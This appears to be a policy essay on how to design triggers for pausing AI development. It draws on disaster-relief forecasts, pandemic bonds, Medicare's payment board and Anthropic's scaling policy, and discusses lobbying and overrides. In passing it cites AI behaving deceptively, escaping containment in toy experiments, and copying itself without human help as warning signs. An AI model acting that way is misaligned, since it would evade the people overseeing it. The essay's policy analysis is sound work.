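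### Retroactive if-then commitments

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online post, proposes that people deal with thresholds that keep moving by acting as though they had written if-then commitments several years ago. In 2020, the post suggests, they might have agreed to pause if AI behaved deceptively, escaped containment in a toy experiment, or showed some ability to act as an agent. The post argues that AI has now done all these things or come close, so developers should pause at least until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are necessary and the companies have put them in place.

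The obvious reply is that nobody agreed to this list in 2020, and its author wrote it knowing what AI had done since. Suppose there were ten plausible warning signs, each with a 20% chance of appearing by now even if AI was safe. The chance that at least one would have appeared is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%,

and someone who wanted a pause could choose that one. An opponent could just as easily imagine a commitment to pause only after AI had caused $10 billion of damage.

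Since 2020, companies have also released many AI agents without a catastrophe, which is some evidence that a threshold of "some degree" of agency would have been too low. A supporter could answer that the danger comes from more capable agents, so the record of earlier ones is weak evidence.

The post considers the objection that AI may not quite have met the conditions, and answers that developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, not only when it is definitely dangerous. This policy is reasonable, but it gives up the main advantage of an evidence trigger, which is that people can check whether it has fired.

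The idea works better for existing commitments. If a company changes a threshold, it could test its next few models against both the old and new wording and publish the results. Everyone could then see whether the change had prevented a pause.

### The Red Cross's forecast triggers

Disaster relief agencies have used both kinds of trigger to release money. Over the past decade, the Red Cross and Red Crescent have written early action protocols, which specify a forecast threshold, the actions to take when it is reached, and the funding for them. The Philippine typhoon protocol, for example, takes effect when a model predicts that a storm will destroy more than 10% of the houses in at least three municipalities.

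People usually choose a threshold by testing it on old forecasts and counting the errors. Suppose there were six severe floods in 30 years, and a trigger set at a 50% chance of flooding would have fired eight times, five of them before a flood. It would have caught five of the six floods, a hit rate of 83%, and three of its eight alarms, or 38%, would have been false. Suppose a 70% threshold would have fired four times, three of them before a flood. Raising the threshold to 70% would then cut the share of false alarms to 25%, but it would also cut the hit rate to 50%.

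Coughlan de Perez and colleagues developed a method of this kind for the Uganda Red Cross in a 2016 study. They first ask how often the agency is willing to "act in vain" for each action. Water purification tablets are cheap and keep for weeks, so the agency can tolerate more false alarms for them than for an evacuation. An action counts as a success if the flood comes while the action is still useful, even if the forecast had the date wrong.

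Bangladesh used a two-step trigger in 2020, with money from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund. On 4 July, a global model put the chance of a severe flood above 50%, and aid agencies got ready. The national five-day forecast confirmed the danger on 11 July, which released $5.2 million. Without that confirmation, the agencies would have stopped. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that households that received about $53 in cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Many Red Cross protocols have a similar stop rule, so a changed forecast can end the action before the agency has spent most of the money.

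There is still little evidence on real hit rates. A trigger for a flood that happens once in five years fires only about twice in a decade, so most of the published figures come from old forecasts. False alarms also do less harm in disaster relief than they would with AI, because a poor family still benefits from $53 if the flood doesn't come, while a developer gains almost nothing from an unnecessary pause.

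### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold pandemic bonds and related contracts that could provide up to $425 million to poor countries during an outbreak. Investors earned high interest (6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above Libor, depending on the bond) but would lose some or all of their money if the trigger fired.

It was an evidence trigger. For a coronavirus, it was met only once at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, at least 250 people had died, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases in poorer countries were growing. The payment increased with the number of deaths, up to 2,500 deaths.

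China reported the first Covid cases on 31 December 2019. By the end of February, the disease had killed more than 2,500 people in China and more than 20 in Iran, so the death toll was already high enough for the full coronavirus payment. But the 12 weeks didn't end until late March, and the company that checked the data didn't confirm that the outbreak had met every condition until 17 April, 108 days after the first report. By then, about 140,000 people had died. The bonds and contracts then paid $196 million, shared between 64 countries.

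Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had already warned in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds would pay out too late to be useful. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo eventually killed more than 2,200 people but did not trigger the bonds, because only a handful of the deaths were in a second country. A separate cash fund, which officials could release at their discretion, paid about $61 million. In 2020, the World Bank abandoned its plan for a second set of bonds.

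The trigger was quite resistant to manipulation once the bonds were on sale, since investors couldn't change the number of deaths. The investors' interests mattered earlier, because the bank had to offer terms they would accept. A government that wanted to avoid travel bans could also delay a payment by testing few people and reporting few deaths.

If the bonds had instead paid when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, on 30 January, the money could have come 78 days sooner. But that declaration is a judgment about how an outbreak may develop, and governments with a lot to gain or lose can lobby the people who make it.

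### Combining the two triggers

A government can combine the two kinds of trigger by requiring both to fire before a pause, or by letting either one start it. It could also use the forecast trigger to start cheap, reversible preparations and the evidence trigger to start the pause.

Suppose a forecast trigger catches 80% of dangers in time and fires in 20% of safe years, while an evidence trigger catches 60% in time and fires in 5% of safe years. Suppose also that the two triggers make mistakes independently. These figures are invented. For the last row, suppose in addition that half of the evidence trigger's failures happen only because the safeguards weren't ready, and that the preparations prevent those failures whenever the forecast trigger fires.

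| Rule for starting a pause | Dangers caught in time | Safe years with a pause | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 80% | 20% | Anyone who can move the forecast |
| Evidence alone | 60% | 5% | Anyone who can influence the test |
| Both required | 48% | 1% | Opponents, who have to block only one trigger |
| Either is enough | 92% | 24% | Supporters, who have to fire only one trigger |
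| Forecast starts preparations, evidence starts the pause | 76% | 5% | Anyone who can influence the test |

Manipulation changes the comparison. Suppose an interested party has a 30% chance of successfully manipulating the forecast and an independent 10% chance of successfully manipulating the evidence. If both triggers have to fire, a developer that wants to prevent a pause succeeds 37% of the time, because it has to block only one of them. If either trigger is enough, the developer has to block both and succeeds only 3% of the time. A supporter who wants to start an unnecessary pause succeeds 3% of the time if both triggers have to fire and 37% of the time if either is enough.

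The 3% is probably too optimistic in the developer's case. If the developer hides a dangerous test result, the evidence trigger doesn't fire and the honest forecast also falls, so one act can defeat both triggers.

Requiring both triggers also gives up the main advantage of forecasting, because the pause can't start until the slower trigger fires, usually the evidence trigger. The pandemic bonds had this weakness. Each condition was defensible, but the bonds couldn't pay out until the last one was met. Requiring both makes sense mainly when a false alarm would be extremely damaging and there is plenty of time.

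Letting either a forecast or evidence start a pause makes sense when a missed danger is much worse than an unnecessary pause. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress works this way, because the company counts a doubling that it either observes or expects. But Anthropic judges both conditions itself, so having two gives outsiders little extra protection. If an independent panel made the forecast and the threshold was sharp, a panelist who supported a pause could still easily start one, however good the tests were.

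Using the forecast only to trigger preparations reduces the temptation to exaggerate. If the preparations cost developers 5% as much as a pause, most people's stake in the forecast is about 5% as large, and under a gradual rule they would exaggerate only 5% as much. They may have a further stake if they expect the preparations to make a pause more or less likely.

Early preparation also allows a smaller safety margin. If four of the six months of work on safeguards are already done, the margin covers only the remaining two months, so it falls from 3.2 to about 1.5. In the earlier example, the evidence trigger could then fire at 109 hours instead of 50, and developers could keep working about four months longer without losing safety.

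If a developer kept the forecast low, preparations would not have started by the time a trigger set at 109 hours was reached, leaving two months for six months of work. The government could prevent this by making the threshold depend on the preparations. The pause would start at 50 hours by default, and at 109 hours only if an independent auditor had confirmed that the developer's safeguards were two months from completion. A developer that suppressed the forecast and put off the work would then face an earlier pause, although it would also have a new reason to pressure the auditor.

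## Overrides, lobbying and the choice between rules and discretion

A trigger with honest forecasters and a sensible threshold can still fail if the government cancels the pause a week after it starts. This can happen because the companies that have to stop work know what the pause costs them, while the people it protects may never learn that they were in danger.

### Why the pressure peaks when a trigger fires

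Suppose a six-month pause would cost developers $5 billion, and there is a 5% chance that it starts this year. The expected cost is $250 million beforehand and $5 billion once the pause starts, so developers should then be willing to spend up to twenty times as much to stop it. If five companies share the cost equally, each has $1 billion at stake. If the pause averts an expected $50 billion of harm to 330 million Americans, each of them gains about $150, which is too little to make many people lobby for it.

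A government may want to cancel the pause even if nobody lobbies it to. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, explains why a government may sincerely announce a policy and later abandon it. In one example, the government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. But once the houses exist, building dams to protect them becomes its best option. People expect this and build the houses, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

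A pause trigger has the same problem. A developer that expects the government to enforce a pause has a reason to pay for safeguards that keep the forecast below the threshold, but one that expects the government to give in will spend the money on a bigger training run. By the time the trigger fires, thousands of jobs and a good part of the stock market may depend on that run, and cancelling the pause can look like the responsible choice. The AI Futures Project considers this a reason to start slowing AI early, because a government that plans to wait until AI can automate coding may change its mind when the time comes.

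### Where lobbyists spend their money

Let *O* be the most that lobbyists can offer an official, for example in campaign donations or new jobs in the official's district. Let *K* be the smallest offer that would make up for the votes and reputation the official would lose by cancelling the pause. The official cancels the pause when *O* is greater than *K*.

A government can raise *K*, but lobbyists can also try to change the threshold or the wording of the question. If those changes have political costs of *T* and *Q*, the lobbyists can get their way when

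*O* > min(*K*, *T*, *Q*).

Suppose *K* is $200 million when a simple majority can cancel the pause. Developers who would lose $5 billion can easily afford that. Requiring a larger majority might raise *K* to $8 billion, which would protect the pause once it had started. But raising the threshold from 10% to 15% a year earlier, in a technical regulation that few people read, might cost only $50 million. That change is worth less to developers than cancelling a pause, because the pause may never happen, but it is still worth $250 million if it removes a 5% chance of a $5 billion loss.

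The threshold and the question therefore need about as much protection as the pause itself. Changes to either could take effect a year after adoption, so that nobody can be sure when adopting them which side will benefit. But correcting a real mistake would also take a year.

### An escape clause that is costly to use

Making overrides impossible would stop the lobbying for them, but some pauses will be mistakes, and nobody could then override those. The economist Susanne Lohmann studied this trade-off for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and it incurs a penalty if it overrules the banker. Without a penalty, the banker has no real independence, but if overruling is impossible, the banker may respond badly to an extreme shock. Lohmann showed that the best penalty is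 greater than zero but not so large that the government would never overrule the banker.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, where a pause costs 10 units and averts a harm of 100, so it is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%. Suppose lobbying makes the government count the cost as 15 units. If overrides are free, it will cancel the pause whenever new evidence puts the risk below 15%. If an override costs it 5 units, it will cancel only when the risk is below 10%, the correct threshold. If an override costs it 20 units, it will never cancel, even if the risk turns out to be zero.

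The best cost in this example equals the amount by which lobbying distorts the government's judgment, which nobody can measure precisely.

In Lohmann's model, the government never overrules the banker, because in a crisis the banker gives way just enough to prevent it. A forecasting panel that feared an override could similarly keep its forecast at 9.9%. The forecast would then be wrong, and there would be no override for anyone to criticise.

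### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise to pause AI development, which the company weakened and then dropped.

| Version | What would delay training | What would let the company carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A model passes a warning test before the next level of safeguards is ready | A finding that the test was too cautious, or an "extreme emergency" |
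| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Safeguards are too weak to keep the risk acceptable | A rival passes the same threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards, and its own are too weak | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, or it catches up with its rivals' safeguards |

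In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outstripped its ability to make them safe, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, it called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic's original escape clause was hard to use, much as Lohmann would recommend. The company could substantially loosen its restrictions only in an emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. It would also have to consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

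The policy also gave Anthropic an easier way to end a pause, though. If a model passed a warning test, Anthropic would stop training and, while losing money from the pause, judge for itself whether the test had been too cautious. If it decided the test was too cautious, it could write new tests, get its board to approve the change and resume training.

Anthropic also planned to forecast, before each training run, how likely the new model was to reach the next danger level. These forecasts would inform executives and the board but were "not hard commitments". The company had promised to pause, but chose not to make the pause depend on these forecasts.

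According to GovAI, the second version widened the escape clause to cover any rival on course to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. That situation was far more likely than a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe. In return, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate. But the policy's opening summary still described a commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic kept that wording in May 2025. GovAI writes that many people thought the promise was binding and that the company failed to correct them.

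### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main argument in February 2026 was that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the company that had paused could no longer do useful safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

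Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the US government had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable national intelligence services.

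Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept the promise and defined the future safeguards to be easy to achieve. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That is to its credit, since quietly changing the wording would have attracted much less criticism.

GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. Its researchers had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest change to a promise the company would not keep. But they also thought that dropping the promise made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

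Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better ways to block dangerous biological and chemical requests, which it introduced in May 2025. A promise to pause can apparently do some good even if the company never has to keep it. But Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of the promise before it had to act on it, as Kydland and Prescott would have predicted.

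The remaining promises are easier to escape than to activate. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety argument if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model too. It can end the delay as soon as it no longer believes that it has a significant lead, and commercial pressure could make a company quicker to decide that its lead is gone.

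### The November 2026 training delay

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that the company wanted better security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He doesn't mention a threshold, test result or forecast there.

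The delay was therefore a use of discretion. Anthropic chose how long it would last and what standard the company had to meet, and will decide whether it has met that standard. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

This is evidence that discretion can make a company more cautious than its rules require. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

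But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that it had moved many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is harder to explain as a publicity exercise. A trigger with a published condition wouldn't show how much the company gave up, but it would let people check whether training resumed too early.

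Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise has no threshold, and Anthropic alone judges whether the condition is met.

### The leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

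Under such a law, a forecast trigger would be nearly useless by itself. If a panel put the chance of disaster within a year at 10%, the government would still have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent. The developer could keep working during the case, and would probably have better lawyers and more information about the model.

A reasonable argument for involving a court is that a judge could stop a government from using a vague safety power to punish a company it disliked. But the court could review a pause after it had started, so that the public didn't bear the whole risk of delay. For example, the government might have to justify the pause within 30 days and compensate the developer if it couldn't. About six weeks after the leak, Amodei published an outline for legislation that included limits on the speed of AI self-improvement.

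### Medicare's Independent Payment Advisory Board

The closest public precedent for a forecast trigger is probably the Independent Payment Advisory Board, which Congress created in 2010 to control spending on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Every year, Medicare's chief actuary would compare a five-year average of growth in spending per person, based partly on forecasts, with a target set by a formula. If growth exceeded the target, the board's 15 experts would have to propose cuts.

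The cuts would take effect automatically unless Congress passed a law that saved as much money in another way. The Senate could waive that requirement only with a three-fifths majority. If the board failed to act, or had no members, the health secretary would have to write the proposal.

Congress had good reason to make overrides difficult. An earlier formula was supposed to cut doctors' Medicare fees when spending grew too fast. It did so in 2002, and Congress then passed 17 laws to prevent or postpone further cuts before abolishing the formula in 2015.

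The new trigger never fired. In the first official comparison, in 2013, the actuary put spending growth at 1.15% a year and the target at 3.03%. Growth was also below the target in the next four comparisons. In 2016 Medicare's trustees expected the trigger to fire in 2017. It didn't, and they moved the expected date to 2021.

Hospitals won an exemption from most of the board's cuts until 2020. Doctors' groups and drug companies campaigned for repeal before the board could make any cuts, and many politicians in both parties disliked giving up control of Medicare. Critics said the board would ration care, although the law prohibited this. Neither President Obama nor President Trump appointed any members.

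Congress abolished the board in February 2018. The original law had included a special procedure for doing this in 2017, which required the votes of three-fifths of all members of each chamber, or 261 in the House. Congress instead put the repeal in a large budget bill, which passed the House by 240 votes to 186. The supermajority rule offered little protection, because an ordinary law could repeal it. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that abolishing the board would cost $17.5 billion over ten years.

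The forecast seems to have worked well. Opponents mostly attacked the board's powers, not the actuary's calculations. An AI trigger would face the same risk of repeal in the years before it fired, and its forecasts would be much easier to dispute than Medicare's accounts.

### A speed limit that needs no commitment

Governments break promises partly because they no longer want to do what they promised. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes a policy that avoids this problem. Under this policy, the government caps how far a company can scale up its technology in each period, and adjusts future caps as it learns more.

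In their model, scaling up the technology will either help or harm society, nobody knows which, and the company can't reverse the process. The company and the government both learn from larger-scale use and over time, but the company always knows at least as much as the government. The company is also more willing to gamble than society is, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it captures an unusually large share of the gains.

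The government works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and sets that as the speed limit. The company can choose any speed up to the limit and pays no tax.

For example, suppose society would gain 10 units from the next step if the technology is good and lose 100 if it is bad, while the company would gain 10 or lose 20. Society should want the step if the chance that the technology is bad is below 9.1%, but the company will want it if that chance is below 33%. If the company holds back voluntarily, it must think that chance is above 33%, and at that level society should want it to hold back too.

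If the government puts the danger at 5%, letting the company take the step is worth 4.5 units to society on average. If there is a one in ten chance that the company will privately discover that the danger is really 40%, the average gain rises to 7.9 units, because the company would stop by itself after discovering this. But if the company discovers that the danger is 20%, it will go ahead, and the speed limit won't prevent that.

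Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the company learns and however much it likes this kind of gambling. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the government never has a reason to abandon, because at every stage no replacement would do at least as well in all cases and better in some.

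A fixed six-month pause lacks this property. If reassuring evidence arrives after two months, the government will want to break its promise. Under an adaptive speed limit, it can allow more growth without breaking a promise.

But the proof assumes that the government wants what is best for society, so it leaves out lobbying. A developer that would have lobbied to cancel a pause could instead lobby for a slightly higher limit every month, and the public would have no single override to notice and oppose. The model also has only one company, so no rival can overtake it, and it assumes that the government can enforce the limit perfectly. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. If the government relied on a forecasting panel to set the limit, interested forecasters could distort it, as they could any other gradual action.

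### Ways to design an override

If a government does use a pause that needs commitment, it can make overrides costly in several ways.

| Design | How it protects the pause | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | Lobbyists have to persuade more people | A minority can keep a mistaken pause going |
| Published reasons | Officials risk their reputations | Some of the evidence may be secret |
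| Fixed delay before the override takes effect | Critics have time to respond | A mistaken pause lasts longer |
| Automatic expiry of the override | Lobbyists have to win repeatedly | Developers can't plan ahead |
| Equal difficulty for starting and stopping | Discretion doesn't favour one side | Someone can also impose a pause without a high forecast |

Suppose a board of nine people can cancel a pause, and lobbyists have an independent 30% chance of winning over each member. They have a 9.9% chance of getting a simple majority, but only a 0.4% chance of getting seven votes. Requiring seven votes also makes it harder to cancel a pause that is a mistake. If each member has an 80% chance of recognising the mistake, the chance that the board cancels the pause falls from 98% with a simple majority to 74% with seven votes.

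Requiring published reasons for an override costs much less than delaying it, but may not be enough. GovAI doubts that the public would react as strongly to a report admitting unacceptable risk as to a company pausing. A fixed delay is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. If a six-month pause would cost $5 billion and an override takes 30 days to come into force, a mistaken pause will cost at least $820 million before it can be ended.

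Automatic expiry can help either side. If the pause expires after six months unless officials renew it, developers only have to block the renewal. If the override expires after 60 days unless the board votes again, developers have to win each new vote to stop the pause from resuming. With an independent 30% chance each time, they would have a 2.7% chance of winning three votes in a row.

Equal difficulty matters because most overrides work in only one direction. If officials can cancel a pause but can't start one, their discretion can only help developers. Under an equal rule, seven of the nine board members could cancel a pause, or impose one when the forecast was too low to trigger it. Anthropic's remaining promises don't meet this standard, because the company needs clear evidence to start a delay but can end one by changing its mind. The leaked bill doesn't meet it either, since only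 the government would have had to prove its case.

A good rule for ending a pause reduces the need for overrides. Abaluck would let work resume after forecasts had stayed low for a fixed period. Disaster agencies write stop rules for when forecasts change, but neither kind of rule helps if the forecast is wrong.

For an AI pause, published reasons and a short delay are probably worth having in any case. A supermajority requirement is riskier, because it helps only if lobbying is a bigger problem than false alarms, and nobody knows how often an AI trigger would be wrong.

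### When the trigger is wrong

Anthropic's first policy shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated. In 2023 it required stronger safeguards for models that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that these abilities didn't justify those safeguards, and it made the threshold a trigger for more tests instead. Anthropic had a stake in that judgment, but it may well have been right. If it had been unable to change its rules, it would have had to build the safeguards or stop training.

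Koh and Sanguanmoo give a similar example, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. They think the call now looks premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a lot from developing them. A trigger that fired in 2023 would have used up a lot of public patience on models that turned out to be fairly safe, though supporters of the letter could reply that the pause would have given governments time to prepare.

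Some rules also combine promises that can't all be kept. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a government that promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and also to delay AI by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't catch up. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the deadline is 30 months. In the scenario, even a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need 17.2 months to make the final model safe enough. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, the work would take more than 30 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises.

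Gan bases these numbers on the AI Futures Project's guesses, so the 57% is only an illustration. But a government could write down in advance which promise it would give up. The AI Futures Project would relax its risk cap if China sped up, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Without a written rule like this, lobbyists could claim that every override was necessary to beat China, whether or not China was close.

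Committing early to a rule may do less harm than these examples suggest. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares fixed divisions of computing power chosen before and after a regulator learns how well safety research works. Choosing beforehand does nearly as well in the scenarios he tests, unless safety research also makes AI more capable, in which case the regulator gains more from waiting. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work, so this exception is a real concern.

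The risks of discretion depend heavily on who has it. Anthropic's executives may understand its models better than any outsider, but they are also responsible for its revenue. A government could instead give the power to a board whose members own no AI shares and can't work for a developer for several years after leaving. Politicians could still weaken that board by leaving its seats empty, as they did with Medicare's Independent Payment Advisory Board, so the law would have to name someone to act in its place.
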